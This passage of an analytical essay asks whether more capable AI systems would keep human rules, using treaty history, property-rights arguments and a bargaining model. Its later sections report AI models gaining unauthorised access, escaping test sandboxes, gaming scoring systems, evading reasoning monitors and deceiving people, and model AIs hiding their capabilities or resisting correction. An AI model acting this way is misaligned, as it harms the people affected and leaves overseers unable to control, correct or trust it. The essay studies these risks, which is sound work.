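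All of these rates come from alliances that faced a war, so they are a poor guide to alliances in general. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are so credible that nobody attacks their members. States honour 10 of the other 20 and break 10. The measured compliance rate is then 50 per cent, although only a tenth of the alliances failed. *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), a report by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, makes this criticism and considers the method especially unsuitable for American alliances, because wars between states have been rare since 1945.

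The finding about democracies has a related problem. In *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, Gibler and Nieman use data on how alliances ended between 1920 and 2001 to argue that democracies look reliable because they tend to be in peaceful regions. They explain elsewhere that an alliance is unlikely to break if nobody calls on it.

### What separated breach from compliance

The three histories include periods of compliance as well as breach, so one can compare the same rule under different conditions.

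| Rule and period | Who could make a breach costly | What a breach offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee land, 1830s | No outside power; the president did not enforce the Court's ruling | Cotton land | Removal |
| Kiowa and Comanche land, 1900–03 | Nobody, once the Court declined to intervene | Two million acres | Seizure and sale |
| Creek reservation, since 2020 | The Supreme Court | Control over prosecutions | Partial compliance |
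| German arms, 1920–27 | Inspectors and occupying troops | A stronger army | Secret evasion, within limits |
| German arms, 1935–36 | France and Britain, both unwilling | A mass army and freedom to use it | Open breach |
| Hong Kong security bill, 2003 | Protesters and investors | Control over dissent | Withdrawal of the bill |
| Hong Kong security law, 2020 | The United States and Britain, at a price China accepted | Control over dissent | Imposition of the law |

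Outsiders who could punish a breach mattered only if they were willing to act and the punishment outweighed the gain. France and Britain could have acted in 1936 but were unwilling to. The United States did act over Hong Kong in 2020, but China valued control of the city more than avoiding the sanctions.

A court inside the stronger party helped when that party's own officials obeyed it. Oklahoma complied with the Supreme Court in 2020, whereas Georgia had defied it in 1832. By 2020 Americans had relied on the Court for generations to settle their own disputes, so defying it over the Creeks would have risked much more than one reservation. Beijing did not rely on Hong Kong's courts in this way. As early as 1999, a committee of China's parliament narrowed a ruling by Hong Kong's highest court, using its power to interpret the city's constitution. For humans, the equivalent of the Supreme Court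 would be a body that AI systems needed to settle disputes with one another.

Judges also found it easier to side with the weaker party when it wanted less. The Supreme Court gave the Creeks jurisdiction and offered the Sioux money, but it has not returned the Black Hills. The United States has likewise kept to the Rush-Bagot limits on Great Lakes warships, which require it to give up almost nothing.

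These comparisons cannot show which condition mattered most, because there are few cases and the conditions changed together. Historians also write more about dramatic breaches than about rules that strong states quietly keep, which makes breach look more common than it is. But counting broken treaties also understates how badly strong powers treated weak peoples, because a people has to be strong enough to bargain before it can get a treaty. The count leaves out peoples who had no treaty, although they lost more than most of those who had one. The British, for example, made no treaty with the Aboriginal people of Tasmania, and Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which seizing everything benefited the stronger side.

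## Why might more capable AIs keep human rules?

The Cherokees lost their land once nobody could punish the United States for taking it. If humans become that weak relative to AI systems, any rule that still protects humans will have to depend on something other than human power. AI systems might keep human rules because they need rules among themselves and have inherited these. Or they might keep them because training on human rules led them to hold those rules as their own.

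### Humans as retirees

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson described asking his students what kind of robots they would like in the future. Most wanted robots that were weak, short-lived and easily killed. Two dozen experts at a workshop would accept very capable robots, but most thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point.

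He asked readers to imagine having to emigrate. They would want a country that paid for their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. They would hardly seek out stupid and sickly neighbors, or choose a country by its answers to a survey on values. He argued that people should judge robots the same way, and want them to be productive and law-abiding, as long as the robots are not vastly more capable than humans.

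Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will be like people choosing a country to retire in. They will have few skills to sell, so they will mostly care whether the robots respect their property. Hanson thought humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income" in a very rich world if the robots use the same law with humans as they use to keep the peace among themselves. In a related post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argued that modest savings could support many descendants if property rights stayed secure. At 5 per cent interest, for example, savings grow about 130-fold in a century.

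*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, accepts that it matters little if other people want different things for themselves. But it points out that an AI that wanted you to have what you want would be far better than one that merely traded with you. Hanson could grant this and still say that law is easier to secure. His argument is weaker where it assumes that robots would use one law for everybody, because he explains what would follow if they did but not why they would.

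### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi suggests a reason why more capable AIs might keep human rules in *The case for AI property rights*. He asks why the other 49 states don't seize the property of Alaskans, worth roughly \$1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everybody else would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose their property also stop working and investing, so there would soon be less to buy.

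Guive Assadi's main historical example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized factories and requisitioned crops. He says in a February 2026 AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures do not explain the whole collapse.

Assadi argues that if AI systems owned property, they would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if they did not like humans or want anything humans make. By contrast, a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein assumes that AI systems will want to buy human labour.

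An invented example shows how much risk would offset the gain from seizing human property. Suppose humans own 5 of the world's 100 units of property and twenty AIs own 4.75 each. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it equally, each will have 5. But suppose the seizure also raises each AI's chance of later losing everything from zero to $p$. Each AI's expected holdings are then $5(1-p)$, so a 5% chance of losing everything is enough to cancel the expected gain.

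If humans own 50 units, each AI starts with 2.5 and would double its holdings. The seizure now pays unless it raises the risk by at least 50 points. In general, when humans own a fraction $h$ of all property, a joint seizure pays if

$$p < h.$$

The number of AIs does not affect this protection. It is strongest when humans own a small share of all property, because AIs then have little to gain by taking it. Humans need not be poor, since 5 per cent of an economy a hundred times as large as today's would be five times the size of today's whole economy. But Assadi expects AIs to acquire most property only gradually. Humans would be in more danger if AIs became able to rob them while humans still owned half of all property.

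Economic damage would deter AIs from seizing human property, just as fear would. In the first example, a seizure that destroyed more than 5 per cent of all property would leave every AI worse off, even if none of them feared being next. The Russian case is a poor guide to whether a seizure would do that much damage. The Bolsheviks took crops from the peasants who grew them, which gave the peasants less reason to grow more. Humans living on their savings would not be producing anything, so robbing them would do damage only if it also made the AIs that did the work fear for their own property.

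If one of the twenty AIs took all 5 units for itself, its holdings would rise from 4.75 to 9.75, so the theft would be worthwhile unless it raised that AI's risk of losing everything by about 51 percentage points. The other nineteen would gain nothing and have a new reason to worry, so they would want to stop it. Assadi's argument is therefore more convincing against a lone thief than against a seizure by all the AIs, which would leave nobody to punish them.

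### The conditions Assadi sets

Assadi says his argument requires many AIs, gradual change and imperfect coordination. A single AI that could do everything for itself would have no other owners to alarm. He thinks this is unlikely, although some researchers expect AI systems to improve their own software at an accelerating rate. In the model he uses, that happens if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. He thinks past data give roughly even odds that it does. But he expects a shortage of new chips and data to slow the process, so he puts the chance of such runaway improvement at 5 to 10 per cent.

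That is a personal guess, and AI systems have since become more useful for AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This makes the size of the risk more important to Assadi's case, though it does not show that an explosion is coming.

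He expects gradual change because AI systems have uneven skills. When he wrote, the best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. These examples will become outdated, but if similar gaps remain, AIs will spend years working alongside humans in the same companies. By the time they no longer need human labour, they will have accumulated their own property under human law.

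The condition of imperfect coordination matters because property rules help separate parties get along, and AIs that could act as one would not need them. Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate that well. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, are opaque even to the AIs that run on them, so an AI could not easily prove that it would keep a promise. Two AIs might jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them could hide a flaw in the third AI.

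### Could AIs leave humans out?

Even AIs that needed property rights among themselves might not extend them to humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this objection. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens does not lose his neighbours' trust, because nobody thinks the hens own the eggs. AIs could likewise respect one another's property and take what humans have without losing each other's trust.

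According to the page, AIs might not have to guess whether another AI will steal from them. They might inspect its mind, redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or build a new AI that they all trusted to represent them. Humans could not join such arrangements because they could not tell an honest design from one meant to cheat them.

In the seizure example, these methods would bring $p$ close to zero. Each AI would then profit by taking its part of the human share, however small that share was. The page also compares human ownership of most of the Earth to a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. Few people would expect those laws to last, even though nobody can say when the humans in that city would take over.

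The comparison with mice and hens leaves out that humans, unlike those animals, can sell property and enforce contracts, and would have been trading with AIs under the same law for years. Assadi argues that people cannot trade with animals such as ants because ants cannot understand an offer. He thinks people would gladly pay ants to clean pipes if they could. He also points out that Amazon does not take ice cream from a man selling it on a beach, even though the man may never understand how Amazon organises its business.

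The ice-cream seller, however, can call on courts and police to restrain Amazon. Once AIs had surpassed humans, only other AIs could restrain them. The removal of Native Americans shows that a people can sign treaties, trade, farm and win in court, and still lose its land without the majority fearing that it will lose its own land too.

In the AXRP interview, Assadi offers a partial answer to this problem. He imagines weak, middling and very capable AIs that all do useful work. The weak ones will eventually become obsolete, as humans in this scenario already have, but they will still own whatever they saved. If AIs establish that owners who no longer produce anything can lose their property, the weak ones will know that they stand to lose theirs too. The settlers who took Cherokee land had no such worry, because they never expected to be in the Cherokees' position.

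This answer depends on how the AIs describe a seizure of human property. Most AIs would have something to fear from a rule that useless owners lose their property, but none would from a rule that humans lose theirs. AIs that wanted the human share would therefore have reason to prefer the second rule. It would also be easier to apply, since an AI can more easily tell whether an owner is human than whether that owner will ever be useful again. Mixed ownership might blur the line. If humans and AIs held shares in the same companies and funds, someone would at least have to decide which holdings counted as human before seizing them.

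Repeated upgrades might keep AIs from becoming obsolete, but Assadi suggested that humans might then be upgradable too. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, thought upgrading humans would be much harder, because engineers can design an AI to accept upgrades and nobody designed the human brain that way. Assadi answered that the upgrades wouldn't have to be cheap, since humans would have a lot of property at stake.

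Assadi also considers AIs so capable that they would never be the next target after humans. He thinks they might still spare humans, because weaker AIs would become afraid and refuse to work for the same wages. Filan imagines a case where strong AIs do 60 per cent of all work and weak ones do 40 per cent. He objects that the strong AIs could take the weak ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi replies that computers are easy to break, so the weak AIs could threaten to destroy them first. A refusal to work, backed by that threat, could deter the strong AIs, but only if the weak ones saw an attack on humans as a threat to themselves.

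Filan tested the argument against how people treat pigs. If the strong held back for fear that something stronger would later treat them the same way, people who expected more capable AI might stop killing pigs to set a better example, but most have not. Assadi answered that pigs do not respect anyone's rights in return and that most people have never thought about how AI might treat them. He said AIs, by contrast, will know that more capable AIs are coming. Filan replied that even most people who work on the risks of AI are not vegetarian.

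Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing something from humans, and that one seizure would give the others less reason to hold back. If that were the annual chance for each of twenty AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one seizure would be about 10 per cent in a year and about 63 per cent over ten years. Assadi agreed that Filan's scenario was somewhat concerning, but thought that AIs might police one another.

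Assadi puts the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a well-coordinated group of them, that overtakes the rest of the economy very quickly. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, so he has a commercial interest in continued progress. Even so, his estimate implies that property rights would only be a precaution, because a substantial risk would remain.

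### If humans still have something to offer

Humans would have more protection if they still made things that AIs wanted. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, studies an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and can either trade for what it wants or steal it. If humans can punish theft severely enough, the AI trades. If they can't punish it enough but can move to a rival AI, each AI has to limit how much it takes or lose the people it depends on.

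Even if humans have nowhere to go, a patient AI will leave them enough to keep producing. Suppose they make 100 a year, and an AI that takes all of it gets nothing afterwards. An AI that instead takes 40 a year, and values each year's gains at a fraction $w$ of the previous year's, gets a total worth $40/(1-w)$, which is at least 100 if $w$ is 0.6 or more. Even an AI with no long-term interest in humans might have to pay for goods in advance, since humans could threaten to make only what they needed to survive.

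Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that humans cannot punish, escape or persuade to think about the future. But an AI that takes 40 per cent of everything people make is setting its own tax rate rather than following human property law, and humans survive under it without any rule that protects them. Their threat to produce less also stops working once AIs no longer want what humans produce, which is the situation Hanson and Assadi are trying to make safe.

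### Rules that AIs hold as their own

Assadi doesn't expect humans to depend on property rights alone at first. He thinks developers will be able to align the first capable AIs fairly easily, and that giving AIs a right to wages would give companies another reason to align them, because only an AI that wanted to repay its training costs would hand over its earnings. Filan objected that a developer who could train an AI to give away its wages could presumably also train it to treat humans well in other respects, which would make property rights largely unnecessary. Assadi answered that values will drift as later AIs replace earlier ones, and that humans will need property rights then.

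Both positions assume that training can give an AI an attachment to human rules that lasts at least for a while. This resembles how hegemons have won over foreign elites, except that developers can shape an AI's outlook from the start. Filan raised the risk that an AI that cares a great deal about human affairs may be more likely to come to hate humans than one with random goals. Assadi found this plausible but unlikely, partly because alignment seemed to be working.

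The record from 2026 is mixed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which the developer's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models may have thought they were attacking practice targets, so these cases are weak evidence that they were willing to break rules.

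Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. This is substantial evidence of compliance, although many of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do similar harm, and a Claude model did much of the checking. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four cases, which happened in January but which Anthropic did not discover until August.

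In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted against real people and organisations during its tests, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). Their actions included attempts to deceive people outside the test, CBS News reports in *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*. Deception is especially worrying because a rule that depends on humans noticing breaches will not restrain a model that hides them well.

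Developers also report test results in documents called system cards. According to the security company NeuralTrust's summary of one card, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated versions of OpenAI's own coding work and found that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take serious actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low. The GPT-6.2 card, which Mowshowitz quotes, reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

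### Tempting models to overstep

The most detailed evidence comes from a test described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. Anthropic researchers weakened 26 sandboxes, placed something useful outside them, such as a file or a password, and gave Claude models routine maintenance tasks inside. Some tasks were impossible to finish without leaving the sandbox, and some messages stressed urgency, but none gave permission to leave.

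Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* gives results for six models across more than 1,700 scenarios. The four newest looked outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. They misused what they found, in ways no reasonable reading of the task allowed, in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. The misuse rate was 12.7 per cent for the slightly older Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5. Typically, a model that misused what it found had convinced itself that its task permitted this.

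When the researchers described the sandbox and added six rules, the models left it 68 to 96 per cent less often. The newest models then left it in about 2 per cent of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still left it in nearly a quarter. This is good evidence that written rules affect what present models do, but it doesn't show that the models value the rules for their own sake. They may simply follow whoever writes their instructions, which would protect humans only as long as humans write them.

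The improvement also has no complete explanation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that one of the researchers, Oscar O'Rahilly, thought new training against crossing boundaries could be a main reason. But Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that Anthropic says this training is not enough to explain the result of one of the newest models, Mythos 5.2. If developers do not know why a model became better behaved, they cannot be confident that the next model will also be better behaved.

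The security company Gray Swan measured how often models from different developers exploited gaps in a scoring system to get a high score without doing the task, and the rates varied widely. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives them as 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little, but the gap between the best and the worst is too large to dismiss. Learning from human writing is not enough to make a model respect rules, since all these models did that. Whether a model respects them seems to depend heavily on what its developer does afterwards, and a world of many AIs would include those of the least careful developers.

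### Conduct without oversight

Models often suspect they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. In the sandbox scenarios, the four newest models mentioned this suspicion in their reasoning 43 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 29 and 36 per cent for the two older ones. Anthropic does not know whether the suspicion made them more careful or the same training produced both.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest figure, writing down a suspicion that it was being tested in 67 per cent of scenarios. If it never misused anything in those scenarios, its overall misuse rate of at most 1.6 per cent would mean a rate of at most about 4.8 per cent in the rest. That is still far below Mythos 5's 25.8 per cent, so the suspicions that Sonnet 5.5 wrote down cannot explain most of the improvement.

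But a model may suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. If Sonnet 5.5 had silently suspected a test in 95 per cent of scenarios, the same results would be compatible with misuse in 32 per cent of the remaining scenarios, and the improvement might not be real. Mowshowitz thinks that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes silently, and OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

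Even a model that suspected nothing did not face the most important choice in these scenarios, because breaking a rule gained it little more than the completion of a routine task. A model that keeps rules because it agrees with them might also behave the same as one that keeps them because humans could retrain it. Their behavior would differ only if humans could no longer respond. Researchers can try to make a model believe it is in that situation, but they cannot safely create it.

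Results for present models may not carry over to more capable ones. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. The report also lists limits to this argument, including that models' tendencies might change suddenly as models are scaled up and that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

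Anthropic says in its documentation for AI agents that a model's behaviour is not a security control, and advises customers to restrict which networks an agent can reach, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). But O'Rahilly and Kaviani expect more capable models to get better at evading such restrictions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models had already broken out of a test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Clubic. The more often models get past such restrictions, the more human safety will depend on whether they choose to keep the rules.

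## How far are humans and AI like a declining and a rising state?

Whether states kept a rule after power shifted depended mostly on their situation, so the precedents apply to AI only as far as humans and AI are in a similar situation. Five things mattered most: how far and how fast power shifted, whether the stronger side still needed the weaker one, what harm the weaker side could do, whether anyone else enforced the rule, and how far the weaker side had shaped the stronger side's outlook.

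### The shift in power

Between 1870 and 1913 the American share of combined British and American output rose by about half a percentage point a year, so Britain could make concessions one at a time. AI systems could overtake humans much faster. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that people need years of training to become experts, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computers it runs on. The gap could also become much wider. Americans overtook the British largely because there were more of them, with more land and machinery. AI systems might outnumber humans and be more capable individually. The speed and size of the shift are both reasons to doubt that human rules would bind more capable AI.

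Unlike Britain, humans build the systems that might overtake them, so they could stop. But they would need to know how capable an AI was, and Mohseni shows why it might hide this. Suppose humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, but such AIs are rare enough that humans let apparently weak ones continue. Suppose also that permission to continue is worth 100 to the AI. If tests detect hiding 70 per cent of the time, hiding is worth 30 on average, so the AI will hide its ability if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 30. An AI that shares human goals may hide too, because humans who can't tell it from a dangerous one would halt both. A rising state has less room to hide its strength. Germany trained its tank crews in secret, but it could hardly have hidden its population or its steel mills.

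### Need, harm and outside enforcers

AI systems now depend on humans more completely than any state in the earlier cases depended on another. The United States could have managed without British cooperation in 1947, though it would have been worse off. Today's AI systems would soon stop running without people to operate power stations and replace broken chips. For now, this dependence makes human rules much more likely to hold.

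But AI's dependence could also end more completely. Britain and the United States went on trading because each still made things the other wanted. AI systems with robots that could do all human work, including making chips, might need nothing from humans. Mohseni compares this to the fate of American horses and mules, whose numbers fell steeply once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

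Humans can also do the most harm to AI systems now, while those systems run in buildings that humans control. In the nineteenth century the Royal Navy could threaten New York and Boston, which helped keep Canada safe. Humans would lose a similar advantage if AI systems could run in many places, guard their own machines and repair damage quickly.

Humans would also lack outside enforcers. A state can benefit when another enforces the rules, as other exporters did when the European Union's threats led the United States to lift its steel tariffs in 2003. Once AI systems had surpassed humans, only other AI systems would be strong enough to punish a breach, and those would have more in common with the offender than with its victims. This makes human rules less likely to hold unless AI systems compete with one another and rely on the same rules.

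### A rising party that humans made

Humans design AI systems, whereas no hegemon has designed its successor. American officials drafted Japan's constitution, but the Japanese already had their own interests and beliefs. AI developers choose what a system learns from, reward the conduct they want, test the result and can replace it if it behaves badly. If training can give AI systems a lasting attachment to human rules, this control over their design is the most important difference in humanity's favour.

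AI systems might have to be trained to care about social norms, a motive that earlier rule-makers could take for granted in people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this point in the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024), arguing that human laws work because about 99 per cent of people care about social norms for their own sake and will punish the rest even when doing so leaves them worse off. A population of AI systems without that motive would need much heavier policing, including of the police themselves. Still, the Americans who removed the Cherokees presumably had ordinary human consciences, so a general respect for norms is not enough to protect the weaker party if the norms exclude it.

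### A model of leverage and alignment

Mohseni's bargaining model combines several of these features. Humans and an AI population divide one unit of resources, and four quantities decide whether humans end up as well off as they were before AI:

- The AI's *independence*, $\theta$, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without humans.
- The *cost humans can impose*, $\gamma$, is what the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources.
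- The *share humans need*, $x_h$, is the share of resources that would leave them as well off as before AI.
- *Alignment*, $\alpha$, is the weight the AI gives to human welfare, with the remaining $1-\alpha$ going to its own goal. An indifferent AI has an $\alpha$ of 0.

In the worked form of the model, a share $x$ of resources gives humans a payoff of $1-e^{-sx}$, where $s$ is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and $s$ was 1, so their payoff was $1-e^{-1}$, about 0.63. To reach that payoff again, they need $sx = 1$, so the share they need is $x_h = 1/s$. If AI has made resources ten times as productive for humans, they need a share of 0.1.

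An indifferent AI will never give humans more than their cooperation is worth to it, which is $1-\theta$ of its output, where $\theta$ is its independence. It can therefore leave humans a share above 0.1 and still gain from dealing with them only if $\theta$ is below 0.9. This assumes that sustaining human labour and institutions takes no more than 0.1 of resources. If it took 0.2, $\theta$ would have to be below 0.8.

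Competition among AIs would not remove this limit. If several AIs with an independence of 0.95 bid for human help, they could push the human share up to 0.05 but no higher, which is only half of what humans need. The principle of comparative advantage explains why a less able worker can still be worth hiring, but it doesn't guarantee that human work will be worth more than the share humans need.

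Threats can make up some of the difference. Provided that sustaining human labour takes no more than $x_h$, the AI will accept a deal that keeps humans above their old level if

$$x_h < 1-\theta+\gamma.$$

With an independence of 0.95 and a $\gamma$ of 0.08, the right-hand side is 0.13, which is enough. At full independence, humans must be able to destroy more than 0.1 of the AI's output. Suppose they could destroy 20 units. Humans would be safe if the AI could produce 100 units in all, because $\gamma$ would be 0.2, but not if it could produce 400, because $\gamma$ would then be 0.05. A fully independent AI would also be better off without humans, which gives it a reason to get rid of the threat.

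These conditions show only that an acceptable deal exists. Humans may not get it, even if the AI needs them. Suppose the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. It will offer humans just enough to keep them working, unless they could get more from a breakdown. If keeping them working takes a share of 0.05, their payoff is $1-e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.39, well below the 0.63 they had before AI.

Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. A deal that could leave both sides better off existed in 62 per cent of them, but without any alignment, humans ended up better off than before in only 37 per cent. He warns that these figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

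### How much alignment would be enough?

Once the AI is fully independent and humans can't harm it, they will stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. Let $\kappa$ be the AI's capability, meaning the amount of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources. Leaving humans the share they need costs the AI $\kappa x_h$ of its own goal and gives them their old payoff, $b_H$. So its alignment must satisfy

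$$\alpha \geq \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b_H}.$$

At a capability of 10, the AI gives up $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ to provide humans with 0.63, so its alignment must be at least $1/1.63$, or about 0.61. At a capability of 100, the minimum is about 0.94. These minimums apply however the two sides bargain, but an AI with all the bargaining power needs somewhat more alignment, because it chooses the human share and will keep giving only while each further unit is worth what it gives up.

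| AI's capability | Minimum alignment | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power | The same, if human productivity rises with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.73 |

In the two middle columns human productivity stays at 10, while in the last it equals the AI's capability.

The numbers depend on the units, because human welfare and the AI's goal have no common measure. Counting the AI's output in units ten times as large would turn a capability of 10 into 1 and lower the minimum alignment required from 0.61 to 0.14, though the AI would behave the same. So nobody could test a model and certify that its alignment is 0.94. In any units, though, the requirement approaches perfect alignment as capability grows, if the AI's use for resources grows without limit relative to human needs.

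### What institutions add

Mohseni considers the reply that law will protect humans whatever the AI's values are. He answers that AI systems with legal rights will trade with humans only while trade is worth more to them than breaking the rules. An institution can still help by making the AI lose more from conflict, which raises $\gamma$, but that loss has to keep up with what the AI can produce. If a law still binds after humans have lost all leverage, either another AI enforces it or something inside the AI makes it comply. In the first case, he says, humans' protection depends on whether the enforcer cares about them, and he counts the second as a form of alignment.

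This leaves out enforcers who protect humans for their own reasons. In Assadi's argument, AIs defend human property because they fear for their own, not because they care about humans. Their power would also grow with the offender's, so the penalty they could impose need not shrink as AI advances. But they might agree on an exception for humans, which would end this protection.

The model also shows how strict enforcement among AIs would have to be. Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 10 per cent of their resources, misaligned ones leave nothing, and AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 30 per cent of their resources, the expected penalty is 15 per cent, so misaligned AIs keep less than aligned ones and die out. If monitors catch only 30 per cent of them, the expected penalty falls to 9 per cent and misaligned AIs spread.

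If the monitors are AIs from the same population, each misaligned AI also leaves one fewer honest monitor. With the initial penalty of 0.15, misaligned AIs take over once they exceed a third of the population. But if humans needed only 0.01 of resources, a much weaker penalty would be enough, so growth that reduces the share of resources humans need would also make their rules easier to enforce.

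### Would an independent AI want what humans have?

Barnett accepts that AIs will find it easier to harm humans as humans lose influence, but thinks they will also have less reason to. He compares humans to today's hunter-gatherers, who have so little influence that hardly anybody's plans depend on defeating them. If hunter-gatherers ran the major governments, people who disliked their policies might have reason to oppose them.

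He also considers the objection that humans might be more like wild animals, which people kill incidentally when they clear forests. He gives three reasons to expect humans to fare better than those animals. Humans can negotiate and make agreements. AIs may protect weaker agents because they could later be the weaker ones, much as people protect the elderly. And humans may be able to enhance their own minds enough to stay competitive.

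The history of hunter-gatherers supports Barnett less than his comparison suggests. Many lost their land because settlers wanted it, whether or not the hunter-gatherers were politically important, and being able to make agreements did not protect them. Mohseni grants that humans would keep their old standard of living if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But humans could lose out without a war if AIs outbid them for land, energy and materials.

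The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI goals are insatiable. When Mohseni reran his combinations with goals whose value does not grow with capability, none required an alignment of 0.9 or more, compared with about 42 per cent before. Similarly, the last column of the table shows that the required alignment stays at 0.73 if human productivity keeps pace with AI capability. It is uncertain how long human productivity could keep pace, since people will always need some land, food and energy.

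The usual argument for expecting AIs to have insatiable goals is that more resources make almost any open-ended goal easier to achieve. Developers might instead build AIs whose goals can be fully satisfied. But if only some AIs were like this, they would leave resources for the insatiable AIs to take, and those AIs could come to own most resources. Barnett's reply therefore works only if it holds for nearly every powerful AI, or if the others restrain the exceptions.

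Even an AI with limited wants might resist correction. Suppose humans value control over the AI as well as wealth, and no increase in wealth would make up for losing all control. In Mohseni's model, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power lets them keep control only if

$$\alpha \geq \frac{\rho g}{\rho g + c},$$

where $\rho$ is the chance that humans with full control would correct the AI, $g$ is the value to the AI of its goal, and $c$ is the weight humans give to control. With $g$ at 1 and $c$ at 0.3, the AI needs an alignment of about 0.63 if the chance of correction is 50 per cent, and 0.75 if it is 90 per cent. More effective oversight therefore requires an AI that cares more about the people overseeing it.

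### Institutions that keep their form

Human institutions might also stop serving people without any AI breaking a rule. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they depended on human work. That dependence may matter more than the deliberate influence of voters and consumers. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue rely less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less accountable to them.

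If AI took over most work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits and use AI systems as officials and police. Elections might continue and politicians might still vote on every law, but they could increasingly rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. Elected officials would then keep their titles after losing the power to protect anyone, as the consuls did under the Roman emperors.

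Redistribution would not necessarily solve this problem. Taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income would protect people from poverty, but it would leave them relying on a government that no longer depended on them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford basic needs. Suppose humans start with 90 per cent of all wealth and earn 5 per cent a year on it, while AIs start with 10 per cent and earn 10 per cent a year. After a century humans would be about 130 times as rich as at the start, but would own only 8 per cent of the total. They would be in danger if AIs wanted the same land or energy and could pay more for it.

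Oil states are only suggestive evidence for this argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions built while a state needs its citizens' taxes can outlast that need. But Norway still needs its citizens for work and military service, and every state so far has needed its people for something.

The post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that humans would still own the companies that used AI and would receive their profits. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. On this view, unless AI is misaligned, power will become concentrated in a few business owners and officials, but humans as a whole will not lose it. Mohseni reaches a similar result for a small elite that controls the chips AI needs. With resources ten times as productive and a capability of 100, the elite stays above its old level without any alignment until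 the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to do the same, even when independence is only 0.5. The gap comes from his assumptions that other people have less bargaining power and lose more if bargaining fails. If those assumptions hold, human rules could go on protecting the people who control the chips without protecting most others.

### The aristocrats who stayed rich

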